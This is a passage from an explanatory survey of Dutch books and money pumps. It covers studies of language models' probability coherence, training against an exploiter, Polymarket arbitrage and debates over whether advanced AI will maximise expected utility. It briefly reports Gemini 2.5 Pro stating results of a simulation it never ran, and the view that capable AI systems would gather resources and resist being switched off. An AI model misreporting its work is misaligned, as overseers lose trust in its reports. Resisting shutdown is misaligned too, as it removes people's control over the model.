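- from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B, and GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol and Terra
- from Anthropic, Claude Fable 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7
- from other developers, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2.

Models released since then could score differently. The study collected 365,100 answers, but 345,500 of them came from GPT-OSS-120B, which Andrews and Sarkar used for their more detailed experiments. The other models each answered every basic question once.

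GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent. An exploiter could guarantee an average profit of $0.0021 per dollar of total stakes against it (95% confidence interval $0.0015 to $0.0027). The profit was at least a tenth of a cent for 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least one cent for six. Rounding cannot explain these profits, since the models reported four decimal places. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average profit of $0.199. The profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent prices, so making its answers coherent would mean changing at least one of the 14 probabilities by about 20 percentage points on average.

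The models differed much less in accuracy. Their Brier scores, averaged over the events, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while the exploiter's profit varied by a factor of about 100. The rankings by accuracy and by exploiter's profit were still similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91, so the more coherent models also tended to forecast better. Some newer models may have seen the actual returns in training. Memorising them could have improved the models' accuracy scores and would also have made the models coherent, so it could have contributed to the correlation.

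### Linked events and irrelevant details

GPT-OSS-120B became easier to exploit when the questions linked several events. Andrews and Sarkar gave it the returns of two stocks and asked about each separately, then added 16 questions about the two together, such as whether both would fall sharply. The extra questions raised the guaranteed profit from betting against the model by $0.0024 per dollar staked, which is more than the whole profit in the basic test.

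Adding questions can never reduce the profit, so part of this increase might come from the number of questions alone. To check this, Andrews and Sarkar compared linked and unlinked groups of the same size. In a linked group, four of the joint events together make up one of the single-stock events. For example, the chance that stock A falls sharply must equal the sum of the chances that it does so while stock B lands in each of its four ranges. The links themselves matter, because the exploiter made more per dollar staked on linked groups than on unlinked ones, by about $0.001 for two stocks and $0.002 for two days.

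Adding irrelevant remarks to the questions had a larger effect, in some cases raising the profit tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar tried seven short personal remarks, such as that the user had drunk coffee that morning or had a phone battery at 70%, and most made the answers significantly less coherent. The worst were that the user was feeling optimistic and that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%". An exploiter that writes the questions could increase its profit further by adding a remark only where it moves the price in a useful direction, but Andrews and Sarkar did not test this.

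Relevant information in the prompt could lower or raise the profit. The profit fell when the prompt included a count of how often past returns had landed in each range. It rose when the prompt instead told the model to count them itself and then apply its judgement, and when the prompt included a news headline about the company. Asking about returns several years ahead roughly quadrupled the profit, to between $0.007 and $0.008.

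Little of this incoherence came from random variation. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, and averaging the repetitions reduced the profit only modestly. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt almost eliminated the profit, so the model could evidently produce coherent forecasts when given the questions together.

### One conversation or many

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar difference between conversations. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B on questions about politics, business and other news, using ten examples of each of three rules:

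- The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1.
- A more demanding version of an event cannot be more likely.
- Two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability.

When each question was in a separate chat, the models broke the rule in more than half of the examples for almost every combination of model and rule. When the related questions were in one chat, Gemini broke a rule in 10% of the examples and Gemma in one of 30.

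In separate chats, Gemini gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. An exploiter could buy a $1 ticket on the weaker claim for $0.60, sell one on the stronger claim for $0.80, and keep at least $0.20, or $0.10 per dollar of total stakes. Gemini also gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 presidential election and a 55% chance that somebody else would. That book earns only $0.025 per dollar, which rounding to the nearest 5% could produce on its own. Filbry and colleagues counted both as violations because an exploiter can multiply any sure profit by raising the stakes, so their percentages measure how common books are without accounting for how much each one earns.

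The paired descriptions were not always equivalent either. One pair asked whether courts would "block" or "strike down" restrictions on postal voting, and a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Gemini gave 30% for blocking and 35% for striking down, which is still incoherent, but a higher probability for blocking would have been reasonable.

An exploiter can still take advantage of a model that is coherent within each chat by trading with it across several chats. If the model sells a ticket in one chat and buys it back at a higher price in the next, neither chat contains both trades. To evaluate its overall position, the model would need a record of its trades that carries over between chats.

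The same problem arises in systems that combine several models or several calls to one model. Kotawala (2026) argues that such a system can be incoherent even if every component is coherent. In one of his examples, four outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, receive probabilities of 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71. These add up to 2.50, so an exploiter could sell the system a ticket on each outcome that pays $1 if it happens, collect $2.50 in total, and pay out only $1. He tried three remedies, each of which either failed or made things worse: letting the models look up information, telling them about the full list of outcomes, and having another model combine the answers.

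Filbry and colleagues also tested how models update on evidence. They invented types of protein, told the models how likely each measurement was for each type, and compared the models' answers with Bayes' rule. In one example, a measurement should have raised the probability of one type to 96.7%. Gemma 4 31B answered 64.3% when it had to reply immediately and 96.7% when it could reason first. In a harder example, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the results of a simulation it had not run, and gave 84.7% to a type whose correct probability was 26.1%. When it could run code, it answered 26.6%. An agent that misjudges evidence in a predictable way is vulnerable to an exploiter that trades with it before and after the evidence arrives, so letting models reason or run code can remove some opportunities for exploitation.

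### Why predicting text can lead to incoherence

Dragonevskiy tested whether a language model gives a claim the same probability when the format of the question changes. He used Qwen2.5 in three sizes (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) and SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters. One format asked for "yes" or "no" in Russian, and another asked for "true" or "false" in English. Profits in the table are per dollar of total stakes.

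| Model | Median profit within one format | Average profit between the two formats | Claims with a profit above $0.25 between formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | $0.024 | $0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | $0.000 | $0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | $0.0001 | $0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3 3B | $0.019 | $0.070 | 7.5% |

Within one format, every median was below $0.05, Dragonevskiy's preset minimum worth pursuing. The smallest model's probabilities for the same claim differed between formats by about 30 percentage points on average. The 7-billion-parameter model did worse than the 3-billion-parameter one. Its answers were almost perfectly coherent on capital cities, but very incoherent on which of two mountains was higher or which of two rivers was longer, where its knowledge was presumably weaker.

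Dragonevskiy also proved that a model can be exploitable in this way even if it predicts text perfectly. Suppose half the writers in a body of text assert a claim and the other half deny it. Those who assert it write formally 60% of the time, and those who deny it 40% of the time. A perfect predictor then gives the claim a probability of 60% after a formal question and 40% after an informal one, because formal writers are more likely to assert it. An exploiter can buy a $1 ticket on the claim for $0.40 by asking informally and sell another for $0.60 by asking formally. The payouts cancel, leaving a profit of $0.20 whether or not the claim is true. In general, if the two groups write formally with probabilities (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, the profit on each pair of tickets is ρ dollars.

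A predictor can reasonably treat style as evidence about which author is writing. Dragonevskiy agrees, but points out that users choose the style of a question freely, so it is no longer evidence about the claim. More text or a larger model would not help, because training to predict text never compares the model's answers to the same claim written in two different styles.

This explains how a model can predict well and still bet badly, but it does not show that every chatbot is exploitable. The proof covers a model trained only to predict text, and developers train chatbots further. It also assumes that authors disagree and that their style is correlated with their opinions. Dragonevskiy acknowledges that his measurements are consistent with the theorem but do not test it.

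Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, predict a more basic failure. A language model spreads its probability over strings of words, so the probabilities of a sentence and its negation can add up to less than 1. In their small example, a sentence has probability 1/4 and its negation has probability 0. If the model sold bets at these prices, each paying $1 if its sentence was true, an exploiter could buy both for $0.25 and collect $1. But this argument applies directly only to the probability that a model will write a sentence, which is different from the probability it gives when asked whether the sentence is true.

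According to Filbry and colleagues, the philosopher Simon Goldstein's 2024 manuscript *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* concludes more generally that a model cannot be ideally rational if it produces its probabilities by sampling words. The measurements are compatible with this, since no model in Andrews and Sarkar's study was perfectly coherent. But an agent falls short of ideal rationality even if it loses only a hundredth of a cent. GPT-OSS-120B lost about a fifth of a cent per dollar staked when it answered questions separately and almost nothing when it answered them together. A developer could also pass a model's answers through a program that makes them coherent before any trade, and an exploiter would then have to exploit the combined system.

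### Training a model against an exploiter

If ordinary training never compares a model's related answers, a developer can add a penalty for inconsistency between them. Dragonevskiy trained the smallest Qwen2.5 model to answer factual questions and penalised it by the largest profit an exploiter could make from two bets, placed either on a claim and its negation or on the same claim in two formats. For comparison, he trained other copies on the facts alone.

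The penalty reduced the median profit on negations from $0.237 per dollar staked to $0.003, whereas training on facts alone raised it to $0.331. But two of the four penalised runs collapsed, and those models did no better than chance on questions that required a chain of comparisons. Collapsed models gave either a probability of 50% to every claim or extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth. In both cases the exploiter has no Dutch book to offer, but the model is useless as a forecaster.

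Dragonevskiy then added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on claims with known answers. The results below are from the best checkpoint of each of ten runs.

| | Before training | Facts only | With both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit on negations | $0.237 | $0.282 | $0.0015 |
| Average profit between formats | $0.097 | $0.116 | $0.041 |
| Correct answers on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |

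Eight of the ten runs met his standard for stability, and one of the other two narrowly missed it. The accuracy penalty alone reduced the profit on negations to $0.118 but did not reduce the profit between formats, so the exploiter caused the fall in that profit. But an average profit of $0.041 means the two formats still produced probabilities about eight percentage points apart.

The model also became more coherent on some questions outside the training, including chains of comparisons, which the exploiter had never bet on. Dragonevskiy repeated the experiment with Phi-3.5, a model from another family, and tested it with a different Russian phrase for "it is not the case that". The exploiter's median profit with the new phrase was $0.005, compared with $0.126 for the copies trained only on facts. It had been nearly zero with the original phrase, so what the model learned was partly general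 and partly tied to the wording.

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was harder to train. The profit a bookmaker could make from it on negations fell to zero, but one of four runs collapsed on factual questions. Four later runs with adjusted penalties all avoided collapse, though four runs are too few to show that the problem is solved.

Dragonevskiy also replaced the exploiter, which had access to the relations between the claims, with a small neural network that had to choose its bets from four genuine books and four decoys, all unlabelled. The network spent about half its budget on the genuine books at first and about three quarters by the end. An exploiter may therefore be able to learn to pick out genuine books, although these claims came from simple templates rather than ordinary text.

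Low profits can also come from overconfidence, because probabilities near 0% or 100% can be coherent even when they are wrong. Dragonevskiy found that the untrained 7-billion-parameter model gave such probabilities to almost everything, so some of the apparent improvement with size in his first experiment came from models that were merely more certain. SmolLM3 did better, as it was much more confident about real facts than about fictional ones. Dragonevskiy read the probabilities from the models' scores for their next word, so some extreme values may reflect a firm choice of answer rather than a firm belief.

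A developer can also skip the training and move a model's answers to the nearest coherent ones. On negations, this raised the smallest Qwen2.5 model's share of correct answers from 52.7% to 61.2%. On pairs of equivalent questions, it lowered the share from 50.0% to 46.8%, because forcing two answers to agree sometimes pulled the better one towards the worse. This is consistent with Dragonevskiy's theorem that moving to the nearest coherent prices improves the Brier score, because a better Brier score does not guarantee more correct answers.

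### Whether models bet on their stated probabilities

All these profits would require a model to trade at the probabilities it states. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested whether models do this, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small. They asked each model for the probability of events from the forecasting site Metaculus. Then they showed it the market's probability and asked it to bet to maximise either its expected money or the expected logarithm of its wealth.

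A model that gives an event a 70% probability should bet on it when the market gives it 60%. No model chose the side favoured by its stated probability more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models chose the other side more often than not. Each model mostly chose the same sides under both goals, so the choices were not random. Most models could also bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin.

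The set-up may have caused some of the mismatch. The prompt told the models that the market was fair, but also told them to follow their own beliefs. A model that took the market's probability as correct would have no reason to prefer either side. Even so, these models would probably refuse some of the trades in a book designed from their stated probabilities. They may still be exploitable, because their actual bets may be incoherent in other ways, but an exploiter would have to offer them trades and see which ones they accept.

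In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared language models' stated probabilities with their medical decisions. They tested GPT-5 with two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks. If a model's stated probability reflects all its information about a patient, someone who has that probability should not be able to predict the true diagnosis any better by also seeing the model's decision. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decision carried information that the stated probability left out. Using it reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama and about 5% or 6% for the others, although the smaller estimates are uncertain.

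Newer models seem more consistent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested nine models, the strongest being GPT-5.6 Terra. The cases were patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a party game, and social science experiments with unknown results. Each model answered 16 questions about each case, three about probability and 13 that required a decision. Smolin and Wilder then checked whether a single degree of belief could predict the answers.

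Stated probabilities predicted the strongest models' decisions well. Given two cases in which a model decided differently, they ranked the cases correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single stated probability provided more than 90% of this predictive power. Weaker models were less predictable, and their decisions depended more on how the question framed the same trade-off. They often needed a higher probability to take an action if the prompt described it as a bet. If they were equally cautious about the opposite bet, their buying price would be below their selling price, and some of the Dutch books computed from their stated probabilities would fail.

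Given these results, the strongest models' stated probabilities are a better guide to what they will accept than Pal and colleagues' results suggest. But the results do not show that the models are coherent, since Yamin and colleagues found that a model's decisions can match its stated probabilities well even when those probabilities are inconsistent with each other.

### Preferences, money pumps and shopping records

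A model can also have preferences that form a cycle, like those of the candidate who pays the dean for each change of post. According to Andrews, Alina Chadwick and colleagues (2025) observed that language models with cyclic preferences can be exploited by money pumps, just as those with incoherent probabilities can be exploited by Dutch books. Chadwick and colleagues also proposed ways to fix both weaknesses.

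Cyclic preferences may be uncommon in simple choices. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 with experiments designed for people. The models' preferences were generally transitive, and every exception was a version that Meta had trained to chat or follow instructions. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility in language models, but far fewer when the models reasoned for longer.

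Economists can measure how exploitable an agent is when it divides a budget between goods. Suppose a shopper buys two bags of rice and four of beans on a day when rice costs $1 a bag and beans cost $2. On another day the prices are reversed, and he buys four bags of rice and two of beans. He pays $10 each time, although the other basket would have cost only $8, so he appears to prefer each basket to the other. He spends $20 in total, but could have bought the same two baskets for $16 by buying each on the other day.

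Federico Echenique and colleagues proposed the money-pump index in 2011. It counts the $4 difference as money an exploiter could in principle extract, which is 20% of his spending. An older measure, the critical cost efficiency index, is based on how far his budgets must shrink before the contradiction disappears. If he had $8 to spend each time instead of $10, he could only just afford the other basket, so his score is 0.8. A shopper whose choices never conflict scores 1.

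Andrews describes a 2023 study in which Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in choices about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Its average efficiency score was above 0.997 in every area, higher than people's scores in comparable experiments. On average, shrinking its budgets by less than 0.3% would remove its contradictions. But each choice involved only two goods and the test used relatively few budgets, so GPT-3.5 had few chances to contradict itself. In another study that Andrews cites, assigning models a professional role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made their choices substantially less consistent, and an exploiter that writes the prompt could choose the role.

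Researchers can calculate the money-pump index for real households from records of prices and purchases, without offering them any trades. The index is positive exactly when the purchases contradict one another, but Andrews notes that it can jump when a purchase changes only slightly. Any change of taste also counts as a contradiction. A shopper who buys more beans in January and more rice in June may want different meals, and an exploiter could not sell him January's basket in June.

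## When an exploitable agent actually loses money

An agent that makes contradictory choices loses money only when someone offers it the right trades. That person must know how the agent values things, be able to supply what it wants, and face no rival who would offer it better terms. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, illustrates the last condition with a man who believes that eating an apple will save his life and would pay $10 million for one. In a competitive market his mistake costs him nothing, because a seller who asked for more than the usual price would lose the sale. But if he believes that only one farmer's apples will save him, and the farmer knows this, competition doesn't protect him.

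### One exploiter or many

Laibson makes the same point about a consumer whose preferences change over time. She owns 3 units of consumption for day 1, 2 for day 2 and 1 for day 3, written (3, 2, 1). On day 1 she ranks plans by

ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃),

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are her consumption on each day. On day 2 she ranks what remains by

ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃.

So on day 1 she gives days 2 and 3 equal weight, but when day 2 arrives she gives it twice the weight of day 3. She is also naive, because on day 1 she expects to keep weighing them equally.

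Suppose she can trade only with a monopolist. On day 1 he offers her (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) for her endowment of (3, 2, 1). This is the bundle with the fewest units that she likes as much as her endowment, and a tiny bonus would make her prefer it. She accepts and consumes 2.91 units. On day 2 he offers her 1.84 units for that day and 0.92 for the next in exchange for her remaining 1.46 and 1.46. This is again the bundle with the fewest units that she now likes as much as what she has, and she accepts. She ends up with less on every day than her endowment gave her, and the monopolist keeps about 0.33 of her 6 units.

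Now suppose many traders compete for her business and a unit costs the same whichever day it is for. Her endowment is worth 6 units, and on day 1 her favourite way to spend them is (3, 1.5, 1.5). On day 2 she has 3 units left, changes her mind, and buys back what she started with for the last two days, which was 2 units for day 2 and 1 for day 3.

| | Monopolist | Competitive market |
|---|---|---|
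| Endowment | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) |
| After the first trade | (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) | (3, 1.5, 1.5) |
| After the second trade | (2.91, 1.84, 0.92) | (3, 2, 1) |

A sophisticated consumer, who knows that her preferences will change, is safe even from the monopolist. She foresees that he will persuade her day-2 self to accept a two-to-one split, and she values his first offer accordingly. The lowest offer she will accept is then (3, 2, 1), which she already has.

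*Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proves a general version of the market result. In competitive equilibrium, no consumer with time-separable preferences makes a series of trades that strictly reduces her endowment, whatever she believes about her own future behaviour. The main reason is that at fixed prices every trade exchanges one bundle for another of equal value, and a bundle with less on every day would be worth less.

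### The theorem's assumptions

According to *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015), the theorem requires consumers to know current and future prices, and those prices must not change from one day to the next. Preferences must be time-separable, meaning each day's consumption adds to total utility by an amount that doesn't depend on consumption on other days. More consumption must always be better, with diminishing returns.

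Without separability, a consumer may want to waste some of her wealth. Selden and Wei describe an example of Laibson and Yariv's in which the consumer cares only about c₃ on day 1, but on day 2 wants to maximise ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂, where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose α = 0.5, prices are equal, and she has 0.75 units to spend. If she keeps all of it, her day-2 self will consume 0.5 and leave 0.25 for day 3. If she throws away 0.25 on day 1, her day-2 self will feel poorer, consume nothing and leave 0.5. Consuming the 0.25 on day 1 would not help, since that also makes her day-2 self less inclined to save. Her day-1 preferences are therefore best served by destroying a third of her wealth. Time separability rules this out, but Selden and Wei show that it isn't necessary and identify other preferences that also rule it out. Gabrieli and Ghosal show that, for some dynamically inconsistent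 preferences, there may be no equilibrium to protect consumers.

Transaction costs weaken the protection. The naive consumer's two trades in the competitive market take her back to where she started, so if each costs 0.01 units, she ends up 0.02 units poorer. The sophisticated consumer foresees the second trade and skips the first. The 2004 version of Yariv and Laibson's *Safety in Markets* likewise concludes that, with transaction costs, Dutch books are plausible only when agents have inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour.

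The theorem also does not guarantee that consumers will choose well. If the sophisticated consumer starts with (2.5, 2, 1.5), a competitive market again leads her to (3, 2, 1). Both bundles are worth 6 units, so this is not a Dutch book, but she is worse off by her preferences on each of the three days. She trades because she can't stop her day-2 self from trading. If she kept her endowment on day 1, her day-2 self would divide the remaining 3.5 units into 2.33 and 1.17, which is even worse than (3, 2, 1) by her day-1 preferences. A binding contract would solve the problem, but a naive consumer would see no need for one, and Laibson notes that it would have to allow for many contingencies and that a third party might help her escape from it. Luttmer and Mariotti also find that, for almost all endowments, the market outcome is efficient from the first day's point of view only if preferences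 take a special form.

Competition can also fail to remove hidden charges. In a model of Gabaix and Laibson's, some bank customers do not foresee extra fees and others avoid them with a little effort. Suppose an account costs a bank $100 a year to run, half the customers pay $90 in fees, and the other half avoid the fees through effort worth $10 to them. Competition pushes the advertised price down to $55. A rival could charge $100 and explain the fees to everybody, but a customer who understood the explanation would stay with the first bank, pay $55 and make the effort to avoid the fees. No bank therefore gains by educating the customers who lose $90. Those customers are mistaken about prices, which the theorem assumes they know.

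### Guaranteed profits on prediction markets

Prediction markets let us see how often exploiters make sure profits in practice. People trade tickets that pay $1 if a given outcome occurs, and blockchain-based markets such as Polymarket record every trade publicly. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* that traders extracted $39.6 million from inconsistent prices in Polymarket questions that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. About $29 million came from sets of mutually exclusive outcomes, such as the candidates in an election, and $10.6 million from "yes" and "no" tickets on a single question. Trades between logically related markets earned less than $0.1 million. The most successful account made $2.0 million in 4,049 transactions, and the top ten made about a fifth of the total. One user bought "yes" and "no" tickets on the same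 question for less than $0.02 each and made $58,983 from a single trade.

These estimates include some profits that were not guaranteed. Saguillo and colleagues counted purchases up to about an hour apart as one strategy, although prices could have moved in between, and they included strategies that left out unlikely outcomes. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) counts only complete sets of tickets that a trader assembled within ten minutes, or bought within about ten seconds of exchanging them through Polymarket's conversion tool. It also excludes single questions, because Polymarket uses one order book for both "yes" and "no". Over the period that Saguillo and colleagues studied, this stricter count gives profits of $291,424. That figure probably underestimates exploiters' total earnings, but it is better evidence of sure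 profits.

Polymarket's conversion tool shows why it matters how quickly an exploiter can get the money out. Suppose one of three candidates, A, B and C, must win. A "no" ticket on A and a "no" ticket on B together pay $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins, the same as $1 in cash plus a "yes" ticket on C. Polymarket lets traders exchange the first pair for the second at any time. If the "no" tickets cost $0.60 each and a "yes" on C sells for $0.25, an exploiter can spend $1.20, convert the tickets, sell the "yes" on C, and have $1.25 within seconds. Polymarket has no tool for the reverse exchange, so an exploiter who finds "yes" tickets too cheap has to buy one on every candidate and wait for the result.

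Across all their data, Gebele and colleagues estimate that exploiters earned $1.086 million through the tool and $32,283 by waiting. Ten addresses received about three quarters of the profit from conversions. The median profit per conversion fell from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to about $0.08 by early 2026, which suggests growing competition among exploiters.

Gebele and colleagues also tracked how long price gaps lasted in April and May 2026. Of 624 gaps, 366 stayed open for at least 50 minutes of the hour-long observation period. Among the gaps they could time exactly, the median duration was 16 seconds when "yes" tickets were too cheap and 8 seconds when the tool could be used, though only five gaps were of the second kind. Gaps that exploiters could cash in immediately were much rarer, as we would expect if exploiters were closing them.

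Gaps in basketball markets were brief and small. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, examined 75 million price snapshots from 173 games. They found seven usable gaps within single markets, which lasted a median of 3.6 seconds. An exploiter who put at most $100 into each would have made $210 in all. They found another 290 between markets, for example when a ticket on a team winning cost less than a ticket on the same team winning by at least two points. During play, these lasted a median of 16 seconds and the median return was about 1%. In more than three quarters of them, an exploiter could trade an average of only about 15 tickets, for a profit of about 15 cents.

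Larger price gaps persist between platforms. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, matched equivalent questions on different platforms and found that prices typically still differed by 2% to 4% after trading costs, even in the busiest markets. An exploiter has to buy a ticket on each platform and hold both until the event is settled, and similar questions may not be the same bet. Two platforms offered markets on New York's highest temperature, but one used readings from Central Park and the other from LaGuardia Airport, so somebody who bought opposite sides could have lost both bets.

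Exploiters can be targets too. *The Ghosts of Polymarket* (2026) describes several ways to profit from cancelled trades. In one, traders post fake opportunities to lure automated exploiters into taking a position, then prevent their own side of the trade from going through.

### Inconsistent markets and inconsistent traders

An exploiter can make a sure profit in a market even if every other trader is coherent. Suppose Ann thinks rain has a 40% chance and sells a $1 ticket on rain for $0.45 on one site. Ben thinks it has a 60% chance and sells a $1 ticket on no rain for $0.45 on another. An exploiter buys both for $0.90 and collects $1 whether or not it rains. Ann and Ben lose $0.10 between them, but each has coherent beliefs and sold a ticket for more than they thought it was worth.

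A sure profit also doesn't always mean that somebody else is worse off. In *Equilibrium and welfare in markets*, Gromb and Vayanos (2002) present a model in which arbitrage benefits all investors through its effect on prices. Some losses may be deliberate. Gebele and colleagues left out a burst of trading in which three addresses made $381,748 in seven minutes, because it looked more like a coordinated transfer than ordinary competition.

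Market prices can be consistent even when individual traders are not. For example, a man who would pay $10 million for an apple has no visible effect on the price of apples. Market data can show how quickly exploiters act and how much they earn, but we have to test a particular agent to find out whether it is exploitable.

### What each defence costs

An agent that knows it may be exploitable can refuse all trades, but it then gives up every honest gain. If honest offers earn the agent $0.10 each and exploitative ones cost it $0.20, refusing everything leaves it better off only when more than a third of the offers are exploitative. Refusing only the exploitative offers would be better, but an agent that could reliably identify them would hardly need to refuse all trades.

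An agent gives up less by quoting separate buying and selling prices. The agent that values tickets on rain and no rain at $0.60 each is $0.10 away from coherent prices on both. If it buys at $0.50 and sells at $0.70, nobody can make a Dutch book against it, but it will turn down a ticket at $0.55 that it thinks is worth $0.60. An agent whose prices are all within a cent of coherent ones needs a margin of only a cent on each side, but it has to know how large its errors could be. The margin also doesn't stop the schemes that use news to exploit a maxmin agent.

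Professional traders use this defence when prices become hard to judge. In Cheng and colleagues' data, the median gap between buying and selling prices rose from 3.9% before a game to 10.3% during play and 75.3% after it, when traders withdrew their offers. Anyone who leaves an old offer standing may become the easiest to exploit. In the game that produced most of the profit from single markets, traders withdrew during a one-sided finish, and exploiters could take the outdated offers that remained.

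An agent can also watch for a pattern in the trades. The candidate who pays the dean $60 to return to his original post could refuse to repeat the cycle. This limits his loss to one cycle, but only if he remembers the earlier trades and recognises the next offer as part of the same pattern, which the dean could disguise by changing the job titles slightly. A strict rule against paying to return to something he once had would also stop him from going back when his circumstances had changed.

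Finally, the agent can change its preferences. The candidate's cycle disappears if he stops preferring the full professorship to the associate one. But he will then pay $20 to move from full to associate professor, which leaves him worse off by his old preferences. So an agent that cares about its present preferences has a reason not to change them. A resolute agent can keep its preferences, but it must sometimes act against them.

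### Whether advanced AI will avoid exploitation

Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the risks of advanced AI, argued that sufficiently capable systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility. *Money pumping*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a strong version of the underlying idea, claiming that an agent is vulnerable to money pumps only to the extent that it violates the axioms of expected utility, so using another decision theory is "bad for your wealth". If the argument works, we can predict something about how systems nobody has built yet will behave. Many people who accept it also expect such systems to gather resources and resist being switched off, since both would help them achieve almost any goal.

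The best argument for this view is that exploitable preferences can waste resources even when nobody exploits them. For example, a delivery robot with cyclic preferences about where to be could drive in circles until its battery ran out. Developers will keep the systems that perform best, and may use AI to improve them further. Since wasting resources makes a system worse at nearly everything, this process should gradually remove the preferences that cause the waste.

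The philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales deny that the conclusion follows. Thornley objects that no theorem establishes what the argument needs. The standard theorems show that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy certain axioms, but they are not about losses. De Finetti's theorem is about losses, but it constrains only beliefs. Money-pump arguments are meant to fill the gap, but they rest on assumptions that an AI system need not satisfy.

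His main example concerns completeness, the axiom that an agent can rank any two options. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none if a dollar comes with the egg. This differs from indifference, because an extra dollar would settle a choice between two equally good options. Such an agent might lose a dollar by swapping the egg and a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. It can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under that rule, it would refuse the second swap, because it has already given up the egg and a dollar.

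Thornley shows that this rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as they are transitive and it can foresee its choices. Suppose it turns down A in order to choose later between B and C. It would do this only if at least one of them was not worse than A. If B is worse than A, the rule requires it to take C. That would go against its preferences only if it preferred B to C, but then C would also be worse than A, and it would not have turned down A. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so Thornley concludes that they do not apply to this agent.

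One objection is that the rule, like resolute choice, violates Gustafsson's Decision-Tree Separability. Even if that makes the rule irrational, a developer could still build a system that follows it. A stronger objection is that an agent with incomplete preferences may miss gains that it would want on reflection. Suppose it cares about two goods that it can't weigh against each other. A coin toss decides whether it is offered three units of the second good for one of the first, or three of the first for one of the second. If it always keeps what it has when it can't rank two options, it will refuse either trade. Accepting whichever trade it was offered would have gained it, on average, one unit of each good. A capable system might therefore adopt policies that weigh the goods against each other, and behave more and more as though its preferences were complete. This would be a reason to expect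 behaviour closer to expected utility maximisation, but the agent that refuses has only missed a gain and hasn't lost anything it had.

Bales questions each step of the argument. Nobody has found a money pump for continuity, the axiom that rules out infinitely good or bad prospects. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid any chance of some disaster, however small, but it gets a lower risk in return, so it has no sure loss. He also doubts that avoiding exploitation is worth the effort. A system loses nothing if nobody is there to exploit it, and one that satisfies every axiom can still lose to fraud, threats or better-informed traders. Fully maximising expected utility can require an impractical amount of computation. Company boards face strong competition but decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences.

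His last objection is that almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. Someone who pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple might value each item most at the time they buy it. We therefore can't use the argument to predict anything without independent evidence about what AI systems are likely to want.

A defender can make a weaker claim. Yudkowsky has suggested that an advanced system might look like an expected-utility maximiser to humans because it has removed every weakness that humans could exploit. Bales similarly accepts that competition will push AI systems towards expected utility, especially in situations they often face and where exploitation is a serious risk. The Polymarket evidence fits this weaker claim better than the original. Price gaps were rare where exploiters could cash in at once, but many other gaps stayed open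 for most of an hour. An AI system that constantly trades with well-informed strangers will probably become hard to exploit in those trades, while its preferences about things nobody trades could stay incomplete or cyclic for much longer.
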